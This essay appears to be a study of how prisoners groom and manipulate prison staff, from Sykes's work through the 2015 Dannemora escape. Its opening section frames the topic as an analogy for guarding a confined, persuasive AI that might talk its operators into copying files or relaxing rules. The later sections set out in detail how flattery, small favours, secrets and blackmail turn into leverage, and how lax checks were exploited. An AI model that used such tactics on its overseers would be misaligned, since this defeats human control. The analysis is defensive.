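# Inmate Manipulation of Prison Staff and What It Shows About Guarding a Persuasive AI

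## Background: why guards can be influenced by the people they guard

Prison officers spend their working day among the people they lock up. They unlock doors, hand out meals and post, settle disputes and answer requests, and nearly all of this involves talking. Some prisoners use these conversations to get things the rules deny them, such as a phone, a tool, sex, an officer's willingness to ignore rule-breaking or, occasionally, a way out. Walls and locks alone can't stop prisoners from talking their way out, because employees hold the keys, so anyone who runs a prison has to consider what else will.

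Officers also have power over prisoners. An officer can make a prisoner's day bearable or miserable and can write a report that leads to the loss of his privileges, and some officers use that power to exploit prisoners, sexually and otherwise. When an officer and a prisoner are close friends, the prisoner may be manipulating the officer, the officer may be abusing the prisoner, or both, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

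AI safety researchers ask the same question about a confined AI, meaning an AI system whose contact with the world its operators deliberately limit, for example to answering their questions. Confinement is attractive because a system with no body and no network connection can do very little on its own. But the system is only useful if someone reads its answers, and if it is persuasive enough, it might get that person to do what it cannot, such as copy a file, connect a cable or relax a rule. Few experiments have tested this exact situation, and the best known are role-plays in which a person plays the AI. Prisons offer a much longer record. Their staff have always had to deal every day with people who want to get out, some of whom are very good at reading others, and sociologists, inspectors and courts have documented much of what went wrong.

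### Sykes and the officer who needs his prisoners

The standard account of why officers give way comes from the American sociologist Gresham Sykes, who studied the New Jersey State Prison in the 1950s and published *The Society of Captives* in 1958. He had made parts of the argument two years earlier in a *Social Forces* article, cited here in its Spanish text, *La corrupción de la autoridad y la rehabilitación* (Sykes, 1956). It described a maximum-security prison of about 1,100 inmates where officers had nearly total power on paper. In practice they failed to report infractions, passed on information that prisoners were not supposed to have, neglected basic security and joined the prisoners in disparaging senior staff. Sykes called this the corruption of authority. He thought bribery seldom played much part, because it was usually unnecessary.

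An officer on a cellblock is one man against hundreds, so he cannot rule the prisoners by force. Threats are weak too, because the prisoners' conditions are already close to the harshest that society allows. An officer who keeps using the few remaining penalties (solitary confinement, lost recreation, lost time off the sentence) becomes a nuisance to an administration that is always short of staff. Yet if his block is noisy, dirty and rebellious, his superiors conclude that he cannot handle prisoners, and they take that into account when deciding on raises and promotions. He therefore has to rely on rewards, but he has few to give. Sykes observed that one of the best he can offer in return for order is to ignore small offences, or to avoid being where he would discover them.

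The officer also has reason to want inmates' goodwill because he might be taken hostage in a riot, and his life might then depend on whether they held grudges against him. Officers hardly mentioned this fear to Sykes, but their wives talked about it much more openly.

Friendship with prisoners also makes an officer easier to influence. Most people in authority can keep some distance by withdrawing to an office or having a subordinate pass on unpopular orders. The block officer can do neither, and if he acts aloof, the prisoners laugh at him. He has grievances against his superiors over reprimands and orders that make no sense to him, and the prisoners sympathise. Some of them impress him, and a badly paid officer may enjoy knowing a famous swindler. He does not really regard others as criminals, such as a bookmaker or a man whose loud claims of innocence he believes.

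Officers can also lose control of their duties through gradual drift, which Sykes called default. An officer lets a trusted prisoner write a report, check some cells during the count, or lock and unlock a door, and prisoners gradually take over much of the job. British prisons use the term conditioning when prisoners gradually accustom a whole staff to lax practice. Taking the job back is hard because prisoners defend the arrangement as established custom, and if the officer himself let things slide, they can threaten to send his superiors an anonymous note about it. This threat is a simple case of leverage, the power a prisoner gains over an employee by being able to report an earlier breach. A prisoner who grooms an employee step by step is usually trying to gain that power.

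Sykes described one prison and said he did not know how far the corruption extended. Lombardo later challenged Sykes with statistics from Auburn prison in New York, while Hewitt, Poole and Regoli supported him with a survey at a federal prison in Fort Worth. Glaser and Fry (1987) thought Lombardo's data inappropriate for the purpose, and their own work in three California prisons supported Sykes on reciprocity and default. This is decent support for the mechanism, but it does not show how many officers give way, or how badly.

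### Why nobody can remove discretion

Prisons could respond by enforcing every rule and keeping conversation to a minimum. England once came fairly close to this. *The Caretakers of Punishment*, an article Scott wrote around 2006, recounts that warders under the old separate system could say little to prisoners and could form no personal relationship with them, and that the authorities permitted talking only in 1922. The change gave prisoners more time together and gave prisons the new aim of rehabilitation. Most officers were hostile to it.

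Sykes had already explained why going back would be difficult. A prison could not for long hold everyone in solitary confinement under constant watch, or let everyone wander freely inside the walls. Prisoners have to leave their cells to eat, work, see a doctor and go to class, and each time an officer has to judge what he sees. A man in the wrong corridor may be loitering, or he may be using a moment without supervision to do something serious. An unpaid gambling debt may look trivial but can end in a stabbing. Most small infractions lead to nothing serious, though, so an officer who treats each one as the first sign of an escape will nearly always be wrong and will then have a block full of angry men to manage.

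Scott reaches a similar conclusion by examining the English Prison Rules. The rules are so comprehensive that an officer could justify almost any action under them, and enforcing them fully would be highly oppressive. Officers therefore choose which rules to apply, to whom and when. They cannot rely on coercion instead, because it works on one person at a time, has to keep escalating, and harms the people who use it as well as its victims. That leaves them dependent on personal authority, meaning their own standing with the prisoners, which they build through the same daily dealings that Sykes thought so corrosive.

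Researchers disagree about whether this is bad. The criminologists Liebling and Price describe good officers as peacekeepers, who get through the day by talking and by using less power than they have. A security argument also supports their view, because dynamic security, meaning security that comes from staff knowing prisoners well and talking with them, cannot work without closeness. Scott is much more critical, and reads most of the research as showing that officers use personal authority, out of reach of any legal scrutiny, to extract deference and keep prisoners in their place. He says this sometimes begins with tests of obedience on the day a prisoner arrives. Both views may well be right about different officers. Managers can find it hard to tell a decent officer from a bullying or manipulated one, because all three use the same discretion and can look alike from a distance.

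### Terms for what goes wrong

The broadest term is boundary violation. Marquart and colleagues, who studied Texas prison employees who had been disciplined, defined it in 2001 as behaviour that blurs, minimises or disrupts the professional distance between staff and prisoners. A boundary crossing is a smaller departure, such as paying special attention to one prisoner. It may be harmless or may lead to a violation.

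Suppose a male officer gives half a leftover sandwich to a woman on his wing who missed lunch. Nobody would notice this between colleagues, but on the wing it is a boundary crossing, because other prisoners see a favourite and, if the prison forbids sharing food, she now knows something he would rather his manager did not. If he starts bringing her a meal from home every Friday and stops searching her cell, he has committed a boundary violation. If they write to each other in secret, or he lends money to her brother, they have an inappropriate relationship, which is a personal, sexual or economic relationship between an employee and a prisoner or the prisoner's family. If he takes £200 to put a phone in the lunchbox, that is staff corruption, the misuse of a prison job for the gain of the employee or of a prisoner. The phone is contraband, which means anything a prisoner may not have. These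 categories overlap, and many officers who share a sandwich never go any further. Nothing in this example shows whether the officer is using the prisoner or she is using him.

Sources differ on where a boundary crossing becomes a violation. Cooke, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Professional Boundaries in Corrections*, borrow the distinction from psychotherapy, where a crossing is usually minor, isolated and benign, and may even help the patient, while a violation is harmful and exploitative and tends to recur. They add that people in both prisons and therapy often conceal crossings and rarely discuss them. The trade site Corrections1 bases the distinction on duration. It describes a crossing as a single event, perhaps a mistake, and a violation as a persistent relationship that involves personal conduct, such as love letters or smuggled phones.

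Kelly and Potter (2023), in *Professional boundary violations in prisons*, define a boundary violation as intentional. An officer who gradually starts to show favouritism without noticing commits a violation under Marquart's definition but not under theirs. Such officers are mostly the ones Sykes wrote about, so Marquart's wider definition is more useful for guarding someone. Kelly and Potter also found little empirical research on boundary violations in UK prisons. Much of the existing research is American, and a good part of that comes from Texas.

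### The boundary seesaw

The boundary seesaw model, which the clinician Hamilton published in 2010, suggests that being cold does not make an officer safe. The model comes from a forensic in-patient setting, a secure hospital where staff have to provide both treatment and security. *Adapting the boundary seesaw model (Hamilton, 2010), to supervise Clinical Nurse Specialists* (Lorentz, 2023) describes how staff there are pushed by patients, colleagues and their own inclinations towards becoming either a "security guard" or a "super-carer".

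Hamilton calls the positions Controller, Pacifier and Negotiator, and Lambert, Chu and Turner (2018) describe them in *Professional boundaries of nursing staff in secure mental health services*. The Controller is emotionally distant, rigid and preoccupied with risk. The Pacifier placates, accepts too much, gets over-involved and is permissive about risk. The Negotiator is between the two, flexible but within explicit limits. A Pacifier can slip into a violation through favours and attachment, and a Controller through harshness that turns into abuse.

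People can also swing straight from doing too much for someone to withdrawing from them. Lorentz saw this among palliative-care nurses. They would do more for a family than the job required, and when the family responded with anger instead of gratitude, they would try even harder. Then they would withdraw, which made the family angrier. Lambert and colleagues explain such reactions with interpersonal theory, in which friendliness invites friendliness, hostility invites hostility and dominance invites submission. A hostile, domineering patient may therefore get passivity from a submissive nurse and hostility from a dominant one, without either nurse having chosen the response on its merits.

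Lambert and colleagues also tested the model, with mixed results. They gave questionnaires and six written scenarios to 63 nursing staff at a mental health trust in the north-west of England, most of whom worked in high security. Staff with a more submissive personal style tended to favour Pacifier answers, as predicted, but the predictors together explained only 12% of the variation. The statistical model for Controller answers was not significant. Some results seem inconsistent with the seesaw model. Staff who favoured Pacifier answers reported fewer boundary crossings, and staff who agreed more with Controller answers also tended to agree more with Pacifier answers, although the model treats the two as opposites. The study was small and relied on self-reports. The seesaw is a sensible teaching device and a fair warning against equating strictness with safety, but prisons have little reason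 yet to use it to identify risky employees.

### Consent, and who holds the power

Lawmakers have had to decide who is responsible when prison staff and prisoners have sex. Section 2243 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers federal prisons and facilities that hold people under contract with a federal agency. Anyone there who knowingly engages in a sexual act with a person in official detention under their custodial, supervisory or disciplinary authority faces up to 15 years in prison. Until 2006 the maximum was one year. The section's only remaining defence, a reasonable belief that the other person was at least 16, applies to a separate offence against minors. Congress removed another defence, that the two people were married to each other, in 2022.

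A prisoner's consent is not a defence to a charge of sexual abuse by staff. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Department of Justice's Efforts to Prevent Staff Sexual Abuse of Federal Inmates* (2009) attributes this to the "inherently unequal positions" of prisoners and of staff who control many aspects of their lives. The employee is therefore guilty even if the prisoner began the affair, planned it and profited from it. Some employees are predators; Cooke and colleagues cite a classification of staff who commit violations, ranging from those who break a rule out of pity to those who manipulate a prisoner for their own gain. Heavier penalties have not ended the misconduct. A Department of Justice working group (2022) spent 90 days reviewing how the department prevents, investigates and punishes sexual misconduct by federal prison employees.

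The legal rule also creates a security risk, because an employee who has had sex with a prisoner has committed a serious crime and the prisoner knows it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General warned that such employees can be extorted and are easier to pressure into breaking other rules. Its staff sexual abuse cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2008 produced 83 convictions. Of these, 23 were only for other offenses, such as smuggling contraband, taking a bribe or lying to investigators, although investigators considered the sexual abuse substantiated. Prosecutors may sometimes have picked the charge they could prove, but the cases still show how an employee can abuse a prisoner and end up working for that prisoner.

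## How a prisoner turns small favours into leverage

In grooming, a prisoner cultivates one employee step by step, from small favours to serious rule-breaking. Unlike the drift that Sykes described, grooming is planned. The best-known account is Allen and Bosta's *Games Criminals Play* (1981), a practitioners' book for prison employees and the general public. The book divides the process into selection, setup and play. In Corrections1's summary, the prisoner picks someone who seems kind, fair or overworked, builds rapport through light conversation, and then gets that person to bend a small rule.

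*Sting* (Topham, 1999), a trade-magazine article, splits the same process into 14 steps that take about 19 months on average. The first 11 steps break no law and involve only minor infractions by prisoners, so colleagues and managers can watch them happen without recognising them. A prison that reacts only to crimes will therefore react at step 12 at the earliest.

Prisoners call this "downing a duck", where the duck is an employee they can manipulate. An anonymous prisoners' text with that title describes much the same sequence.

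### Watching, choosing and testing

The psychologist Anna Salter studied offenders who had each seduced several members of staff. According to Cooke and colleagues' summary of her account, the men used the same techniques in prison as outside, and a long sentence gave them plenty of time to do so. They talked to staff, and pretended to take no interest while listening to staff talk to each other. They noticed officers who seemed unusually frightened, relaxed or strict, and looked for any who had trouble with a marriage, money or drugs, or who minded getting older.

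At this stage the prisoner has only information to work with, and staff reveal much of it themselves. A prisoner interviewed on video for the National Institute of Corrections' *Avoiding Inmate Setups* called personal information the root of every setup. A supervisor may notice officers discussing a divorce at the wing desk, or a prisoner who always finds a reason to clean nearby.

Then the prisoner tests people. In *Power and Control Tactics Employed by Prison Inmates*, Elliott drew on 31 years as a prison mental health professional to describe a prisoner he called Larry. At a unit meeting in a state prison, Larry asked a new officer whether his smart briefcase had been a Christmas present, and then whether he could look at it. The officer handed it over, and Larry put it on the floor and jumped up and down on it. Prisoners on that unit were not supposed to ask staff for personal information,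 so the officer had already let Larry break a rule when he answered the first question. His colleagues could have stepped in at that point, but some of them laughed instead.

### Gifts, praise and the first request

Next the prisoner gives the employee something, usually praise, sympathy or protection. This works through reciprocity, the feeling of owing something to a person who has been generous. In the prisoners' text, the prisoner asks the officer for advice and acts impressed by the answer. Prisoners may also stage a fight so that the friendly one can protect the officer. Protection is valuable to officers because prisoners heavily outnumber them. Joyce Mitchell, who helped two murderers escape from a New York prison in 2015, said that one of them "made me feel special".

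Larry tried flattery on Elliott himself about a week after Elliott told him that regular counselling sessions were highly unlikely. Larry said his previous psychologist had written that Elliott was highly respected and would do right by him. Elliott was starting to thank him when Larry asked when they could have their first private session. A supervisor would rarely overhear such a conversation, but might hear an officer repeat a prisoner's compliments or notice that one prisoner keeps stepping in on the officer's behalf.

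The prisoner first asks for something so small that refusing seems petty, such as a pen and some paper, a cigarette or an extra phone call. Corrections1 points out that such requests appeal to an officer's best instincts, because saying yes feels humane and may calm someone down. Saying yes also creates a commitment, because an officer who allowed the call last week needs a reason to refuse it this week, and "it's against the rules" no longer sounds convincing. The prisoner also learns how the officer responds to pressure, and the man in the National Institute of Corrections interview thought everything depended on that first response. Sometimes the officer grants a favour unasked, by overlooking a minor offence out of kindness, fear or vanity. The visible sign is an exception that the officer makes for one prisoner and doesn't log.

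### Secrets and distance from colleagues

Once the prisoner and the employee are on friendly terms, the prisoner confides in the employee, who confides in return. Larry was head clerk in a prison kitchen, where the supervisor signed the paperwork and left nearly everything else to him. The supervisor mentioned that his wife was chronically ill and that he couldn't afford a companion for her. Larry offered him the number of an agency that placed live-in housekeepers, and two weeks later a young woman moved into the supervisor's home.

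Things began to go missing, and strangers phoned for the housekeeper at all hours. The supervisor told Larry that he planned to call the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer-complaints organisation. Larry advised him to think twice. He explained that there was no agency and that the housekeeper was the girlfriend of another prisoner who worked in the kitchen.

The supervisor had taken each of these problems to Larry. Secrecy helps a prisoner groom an employee. Someone who has told a prisoner something embarrassing, or accepted help he should have refused, finds it harder to ask a colleague for advice, so he goes back to the prisoner. A manager could have seen that Larry was running the kitchen, and that was reason enough to look more closely.

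The prisoner may also distance the employee from colleagues. Topham's list includes a "we/they syndrome", in which the employee and the prisoner come to be on the same side. Later items on the list are allusions to sex, touching and rumours. Corrections1 describes staff who identify too much with prisoners and too little with their peers, such as a maintenance worker who has spent months beside a prisoner welder and now thinks of him as a workmate.

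A prisoner named Larry praised a female psychologist for her work with murder victims' families, and later that week told a male psychologist that her loyalty to those families made her unfit to visit death row. The male psychologist said he saw the point and would raise it with their chief. It is worth asking questions when a staff member's complaint about a colleague matches a prisoner's, or when an officer has stopped talking to the rest of the shift.

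### The threat

The requests grow, and at first the employee may agree out of friendship or habit. When he balks, the prisoner reminds him what the prison would do if it learned about the earlier favours. Topham calls the last three steps the shopping list, when the prisoner asks for contraband or sex; the lever, when he reveals what he can report; and the sting, when the employee must comply or take the consequences. From then on, the prisoner relies on the employee's fear of dismissal and, after serious breaches, of prosecution.

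Larry prepared for this stage unusually well. He recorded the date, time, place and price of every service that staff did for him, and he gave them calling cards so that there would be a record of their calls too. This made it too risky for any of them to refuse him or steal from him. An employee in this position may argue against moving or searching one particular prisoner, or become nervous when that prisoner speaks to a manager.

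None of these signs proves much, because an officer who practises dynamic security well also knows about prisoners' families, gets compliments and has a quiet wing. The most useful difference is probably whether he tells his colleagues about these conversations. If he says at handover that a prisoner asked about his children, his colleagues have the information they need and the prisoner has no secret to use.

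### Why the threat is lopsided

An employee who is exposed can lose his job, his career and sometimes his freedom. The prisoner is already locked up, and if the breach was sexual, the law holds the employee responsible even when the prisoner planned it. In Salter's account the seduction was a game in which "there is more joy in the winning than in the sex," and she found that exposure could even raise a prisoner's standing among the others.

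Prisoners do have something to lose. Larry often went to segregated housing while an investigator looked into his dealings. In response, he forged a memo accusing the investigator of disgraceful conduct, and other prisoners helped him post copies around the prison. Internal Affairs put the investigator through a stressful inquiry before clearing him, so Larry could harm even an employee who had given him nothing to report.

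An officer who complies with a prisoner's demands is protected mainly because the prisoner would lose whatever the officer brings him by reporting him. This protection lasts only until the prisoner finds someone better or gets what he wanted. The man in the National Institute of Corrections interview warned that a prisoner who has finished with an employee will betray him to another prisoner or to the authorities.

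An example with invented numbers shows why employees still comply. An officer does five favours for a prisoner. The table gives what it would cost her, in weeks of pay, to confess everything right after each favour.

| Latest favour | Cost of confessing |
|---|---|
| 1. Allows an unlogged phone call | 1 week |
| 2. Accepts a drawing as a gift | 3 weeks |
| 3. Lies to a colleague to cover for him | 30 weeks |
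| 4. Carries a message to his brother | 50 weeks |
| 5. Brings him a phone | 200 weeks |

Suppose that managers have a 5% chance of discovering each new favour, and that being caught costs the officer as much as confessing after that favour would. After the phone call, the prisoner asks her to take the drawing and hints that he might mention the call. Confessing now would cost her one week's pay, while taking the drawing has an expected cost of 5% of three weeks' pay, which is less than a day's pay. After the fourth favour, she can confess and lose 50 weeks' pay, or bring the phone at an expected cost of ten weeks' pay. Complying has the lower expected cost each time, so an officer who looks only one step ahead keeps complying.

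Now suppose she looks further ahead. If she carries on, she has an even chance of eventually being caught, through a search, an informer or the prisoner himself, and by then it will cost her 240 weeks' pay. The expected cost of carrying on is therefore 120 weeks' pay. After the first favour, confessing would cost her only one week's pay, so she should confess. After the fifth, it would cost 200 weeks' pay, so staying silent is cheaper even for someone who thinks carefully about the future.

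Leniency therefore helps a prison most at the beginning. If reporting the phone call leads only to a short conversation and a note in the log, the officer does better by reporting it, even if she thinks only one step ahead. Once she has reported it, the prisoner can no longer threaten to reveal it. Topham's advice to staff includes telling the chain of command, documenting what happens and learning to say no. This advice is a practitioner's opinion and the phone call example is only reasoning, so neither shows measured results.

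An amnesty for the fifth favour is much harder to justify. To make confessing the cheaper choice, managers would have to cut its cost from 200 weeks' pay to below 120. If staff knew this in advance, bringing in a phone would be less risky for everyone, including officers who do it for money. Managers could still show some leniency, case by case, to an officer who comes forward and helps investigators. An amnesty that covered sex with prisoners would protect abusers.

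Some prisoners will use the threat of reporting staff as leverage, but a prison should not respond by making reporting harder, because prisoners need a safe way to report misconduct. Cooke and colleagues describe a federal officer, Nancy Gonzalez, who had a relationship with Ronell Wilson, a prisoner sentenced to death. When other prisoners tried to tell officials, officers she had previously had relationships with protected her, and the prisoners who had spoken up suffered retribution.

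### What the prisoners wanted

Some prisoners want something other than contraband. For *Prison Guard Predators*, Worley, Marquart and Mullings (2003) interviewed 32 Texas prisoners face to face, all of whom the authorities had investigated for inappropriate relationships with security officers. The researchers called these men "turners". They found that many of them held similar attitudes towards such relationships and that the men were very persistent in trying to start them. They sorted the men into three types, heartbreakers, exploiters and hell-raisers, which differed in motive and behaviour.

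Exploiters follow the sequence described above most closely. An exploiter is good at spotting vulnerable staff and uses the relationship to improve his position in the prison economy. He may begin with a favour or a present and later blackmail the employee for having accepted it. He then doesn't need to make a first request, because accepting the gift is already a breach. Making it easy and low-risk for staff to report early should work best against exploiters.

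A heartbreaker courts the employee. Cooke and colleagues mention a "game" of touching, which he uses to find her limits and make the power difference between them seem smaller. If she falls in love with him, he may never need to threaten her. A confidential reporting line will not help much, because she doesn't want to be rescued. Colleagues who notice the change in her are more likely to help.

Hell-raisers want to cause trouble for the prison and enjoy the notoriety. Because a hell-raiser gains from exposure, he doesn't intend to keep quiet about his relationship with an employee, and he is likely to reveal it even if she complies in return for his silence. She should report him at once, whatever the consequences for her.

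An employee can't easily tell which type of prisoner she is dealing with, and one prisoner may have several motives. The types are more useful to managers, as a reminder that a defence against blackmail doesn't stop other kinds of manipulation.

*Preventing Fatal Attractions* (Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen, 2010), a later article, covers the consequences of these relationships and how prisons could prevent them, again from the prisoners' point of view. It too used face-to-face interviews with 32 prisoners who had formed improper relationships with staff. The matching number and method suggest that the interviews were the same, so the two articles shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Prisoners may well know which precautions hindered them, but their advice on prevention is still opinion.

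### How far to believe these accounts

Some of the informants had good reason to exaggerate. A prisoner who says he controlled an officer sounds more impressive than one who admits he was lonely, or that the officer used him. Salter's remark about winning may describe how these men felt, or how they wanted to appear. Elliott saw some of Larry's exploits himself but took others from Larry's own accounts, and he considered Larry the quintessential con man. The kitchen supervisor story illustrates leverage well even if it didn't happen exactly that way, but it is poor evidence of how often prisoners gain such leverage.

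The practitioners' accounts agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because trainers have probably been reading one another for decades. Topham and Elliott both use the odd phrase "rumor clinic", and Elliott cites Allen and Bosta's book. Some prisoners may have read these accounts too. Much staff training rests on the same accounts, so an officer who recognises the sequence at work may partly be seeing what a course taught him to look for.

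The interview studies are more systematic, but they come from one state's prisons. Peterson and Kim (2025), in *Staff as a conduit for contraband*, note that earlier work did not select people at random. Marquart and colleagues used Texas personnel files instead of prisoners' memories, but their study too covered only employees whom the prison had caught.

Together, these sources make a good case that grooming happens and that its separate mechanisms are real. Reciprocity and fear of dismissal are believable even without a prisoner's testimony. The fixed order of steps and Topham's figure of 19 months are much less certain.

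The most serious gap in these interviews is that they leave out failed attempts. Interviewers heard how relationships with staff began from prisoners whose relationships had gone far enough for the authorities to investigate, but they did not meet the officers who allowed one phone call and then refused anything more. Suppose that 1,000 officers each allow an unlogged call and five of them eventually bring in a phone. The prisoners who received those five phones would describe a steady progression from the first favour to the last, but so would the prisoners if 500 officers had brought one. A supervisor who discovers an unlogged call has good reason to ask about it, but he cannot learn from these interviews how likely it is to lead to smuggling.

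## The 2015 Dannemora escape as a worked case

Early on 6 June 2015, two murderers escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in Dannemora, in northern New York. Richard Matt was serving 25 years to life for torturing and dismembering his former boss, and David Sweat was serving life without parole for killing a sheriff's deputy. Two employees had helped them. Joyce Mitchell knew about the plan, but Gene Palmer apparently did not.

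Catherine Leahy Scott, then the state's Inspector General, investigated for a year. Her office conducted more than 175 interviews, including with Sweat and Mitchell, according to *Ten Years Later* (2025), the Rockefeller Institute's announcement of an anniversary panel. Her findings are better evidence than the stories in training books because her investigators could check what people told them against the prison's records and the holes in its walls. Sweat and Mitchell still had reasons to make themselves look good.

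Matt and Sweat had adjoining cells on the honor block, where well-behaved prisoners lived under looser rules. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Lapses at prison may have aided killers’ escape*, published during the manhunt, describes their route. They cut holes in the steel at the back of their cells, about a quarter of an inch thick, and climbed out to a catwalk. They went down the pipes to the tunnels under the prison, broke through a brick wall, cut their way into a steam pipe and came up through a manhole in the village. Sweat had spent about 85 nights outside his cell preparing the route, with a dummy in his bed. Officers found both cells empty at the 5:30 a.m. count.

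### Joyce Mitchell and the tools

Mitchell was a civilian who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop. The prison hired her in 2008 and, according to A&E, moved her to Tailor Shop 1 in 2013. WTSP (2016), citing the Inspector General's findings, reported that she had long been known for being too friendly with prisoners. Managers still put her in charge of the shop where Matt and Sweat worked. A supervisor testified that she had no other option because of staff shortages and production pressures.

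The prison also had a more specific warning. *Female New York Prison Employee Was Investigated For Alleged Relationship* (Margolin and Katersky, 2015) reported that officials had questioned Mitchell about Sweat within the previous year and found too little evidence to act. The Belfer Center's *The Dannemora Prison Break*, an analysis for people who guard nuclear sites, dates the inquiry to a few years before the escape and adds that the prison took some action to separate the two. If it did, Mitchell still had daily contact with Matt, Sweat's friend.

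Matt began flirting with Mitchell and asking for favours. The Inspector General, quoted by Cooke and colleagues, described these favours as the foundation for the escape nine months later because they revealed that she would break rules for Matt. She started with food and moved on to tools, including hacksaw blades, chisels, a punch and a screwdriver bit. Newser reported that the food included pepper, which the men planned to use against search dogs. *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico* (Virtanen, 2016) recounts that she also smuggled in a road atlas and phoned to ask about rental cabins in Vermont.

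Sex seems to have come late in this sequence. The men began plotting in January 2015 and got Mitchell's help immediately, and by 21 March there was a hole in the wall of Matt's cell. Mitchell told investigators that sexual contact with Matt started in April, according to The Week's *Joyce Mitchell used 'large prison coat' to hide sexual encounters with inmate*. If she had the month right, Matt didn't need to threaten to expose a sexual relationship to get his first blades. He could have threatened to report her earlier favours, but she said she had been "caught up in the fantasy" of a different life. Sweat said he wrote her romantic notes only to placate her. This resembles a heartbreaker's courtship more than an exploiter's blackmail.

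At her sentencing she gave another explanation, saying she had kept quiet because she was afraid Matt would have her husband killed. LoTemplio and Moore reported in *Prison Worker Who Helped New York Inmates Escape Sentenced to Prison* that Judge Kevin Ryan did not find her explanations credible. She also described herself as a victim of sexual assault, according to Fowler (2015). Legally, however, she was the responsible party, and her plea agreement spared her possible charges of sexually assaulting or raping the two men.

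Mitchell had agreed to meet Matt and Sweat outside with a car and leave with them. She confessed that she also knew Matt intended to kill her husband, whom the prisoners called "the glitch". On the night of the escape, she had a panic attack and went to hospital instead, so the two men set off on foot. Nine months of cultivation had been enough to make her smuggle tools, which she could do a few at a time, but not enough to make her do something that would have ended her old life in one evening.

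### Gene Palmer and the paintings

Palmer had been a prison officer for 28 years, the last eight on the honor block. The Meridian Star's *Guard says he did favors for inmates in exchange for paintings, info* (2015) quotes his statement to the police. He had given Matt and Sweat paint, brushes, needle-nose pliers and a screwdriver in return for Matt's paintings and information about what other prisoners were up to. He let Sweat onto the catwalk behind the cells to alter the electrical boxes so that the two men could cook on hot plates. Once, when staff were investigating Sweat, Palmer hid two of Matt's tubes of paint on top of an air vent.

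About a week before the escape, Palmer also brought Matt a package of frozen hamburger meat that Mitchell had left in the tailor-shop freezer. It had no store sticker and contained hacksaw blades. Palmer said he hadn't known about the blades, and the district attorney, Andrew Wylie, believed him. Leahy Scott called Palmer's conduct reckless and called him a "key enabler" of the escape. After the men had gone, he burned and buried the paintings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Second prison worker charged with aiding escaped convicts posts bail*. He evidently knew he shouldn't have accepted them, but this doesn't prove he knew about the escape plan.

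Palmer could see his favours as part of the job. Judge Ryan, who also sentenced Palmer, said a "culture of violence" in the prison had led officers to do favours for prisoners in exchange for information, though he did not accept this as an excuse. Dynamic security also depends on prisoners giving officers information. But Palmer traded access and tools for it, and his informants, who chose what to tell him, gave him tips about other prisoners but did not mention the holes in their own walls.

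A search for disloyal employees would probably have missed Palmer. The Belfer Center draws this lesson for nuclear sites, where a careless insider can make a deliberate one's work easier without conspiring with them. An enforced rule against carrying unopened packages to prisoners would have been more useful than any judgment of Palmer's character.

### The checks that should have caught them

The prison had several checks that could have stopped the escape even with both employees compromised. Other people were responsible for most of them.

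Officers were supposed to search employees' bags at the gate but did not, and Mitchell carried in six hacksaw blades. Keshia Clukey, a journalist who grew up in the area, said at the anniversary panel that locals thought skipping the security check didn't matter because the prison was so secure (quoted in Bradley, 2025, *Looking back 10 years at the escape from Dannemora*).

Prisoners leaving the workshops should have walked through metal detectors, which might have picked up the blades. Lucy Lang, a later Inspector General, explained in Story of the Day's *Lessons the state learned from Dannemora* (2025) that staff let them walk around the detectors instead.

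Cell searches were rare and hurried. An officer recorded a search of Matt's cell on 21 March but missed an 18½-by-14½-inch hole, although the cell was only about 48 square feet, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016).

Mitchell, a civilian employee with only 40 hours of training, openly ignored her supervisors while she flirted with the two men. She then had numerous sexual encounters with Matt in the shop. The department's internal investigators were poorly placed to intervene. Many were former guards who were reluctant to criticize old colleagues, according to WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016).

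Officers were supposed to count inmates every hour from midnight to 5:30 a.m., and at each bed they had to see skin and detect breathing. Instead, they accepted a lump under a blanket, and some falsified records of counts they had not done. They should have made more than 400 checks over the 85 nights Sweat left his cell, and any one of them, done properly, would have exposed him.

If officers had done one count in a hundred properly, at random, Sweat's chance of getting through 400 counts undetected would have been about 2% (0.99^400). He may have been extremely lucky, or the few careful officers may all have worked elsewhere, but it is much more likely that hardly anyone on his block was doing the counts properly.

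Part of this decline was conditioning. Prisoners had complained about being woken, so officers stopped shining flashlights in their faces and pointed them at their shoulders instead. Officers also let prisoners hang sheets across their bars for long periods and sleep with their heads covered. Most of these prisoners probably just wanted sleep and privacy, but they made the escape possible by getting officers used to not seeing who was in bed.

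Nobody was watching the route either. Retired staff told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that an officer had once spent a whole day every week inspecting the tunnels, and that officers had regularly patrolled the catwalks. By 2015 they almost never did these checks. The two guard towers nearest the manhole had been empty at night for years, although neither had a direct view of it.

### What the escape cost

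The search lasted 23 days. More than 1,500 law enforcement officers took part and followed some 3,400 leads, according to Stoltie (2025), in *Manhunt Revisited*. A Border Patrol agent shot and killed Matt on 26 June. Two days later, a state trooper shot and captured Sweat about two miles from the Canadian border. The state spent $23 million on overtime and $573,000 on repairs.

The department suspended a dozen employees, including Mitchell and the superintendent (Lake Oconee Breeze, *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break, N.Y. inspector general’s report blasts*, 2016). Mitchell was sentenced to 2⅓ to 7 years in prison and served about five. Palmer was sentenced to six months in jail and served four months. Sweat, who already had no prospect of release, was sentenced to up to seven more years.

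Other prisoners suffered too. The department closed the honor block, and lawyers filed a complaint on behalf of more than 60 prisoners, some of whom alleged that staff had suffocated them during interrogations or threatened them with waterboarding, according to Prison Legal News. If a prison treats prisoners this way after an escape, few of them will probably warn staff about the next one.

### Which failure mattered most

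If Mitchell had smuggled in the same items but officers had done the night counts honestly, Sweat might still have cut through the back of his cell between rounds. But he could hardly have climbed down several storeys, worked in the tunnels and climbed back up within an hour, night after night. An officer would probably have found the dummy very early. Matt and Sweat might then have tried something else with the blades, but this plan would almost certainly have failed.

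If Mitchell had refused every favour but the counts had been just as lax, Matt and Sweat would have lacked their best means of cutting steel. Still, Palmer had let Sweat onto the catwalk, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that contractors might have left tools there. They could also have looked for another smuggler. They had already won over two employees, and the gate officers weren't searching anyone's bag.

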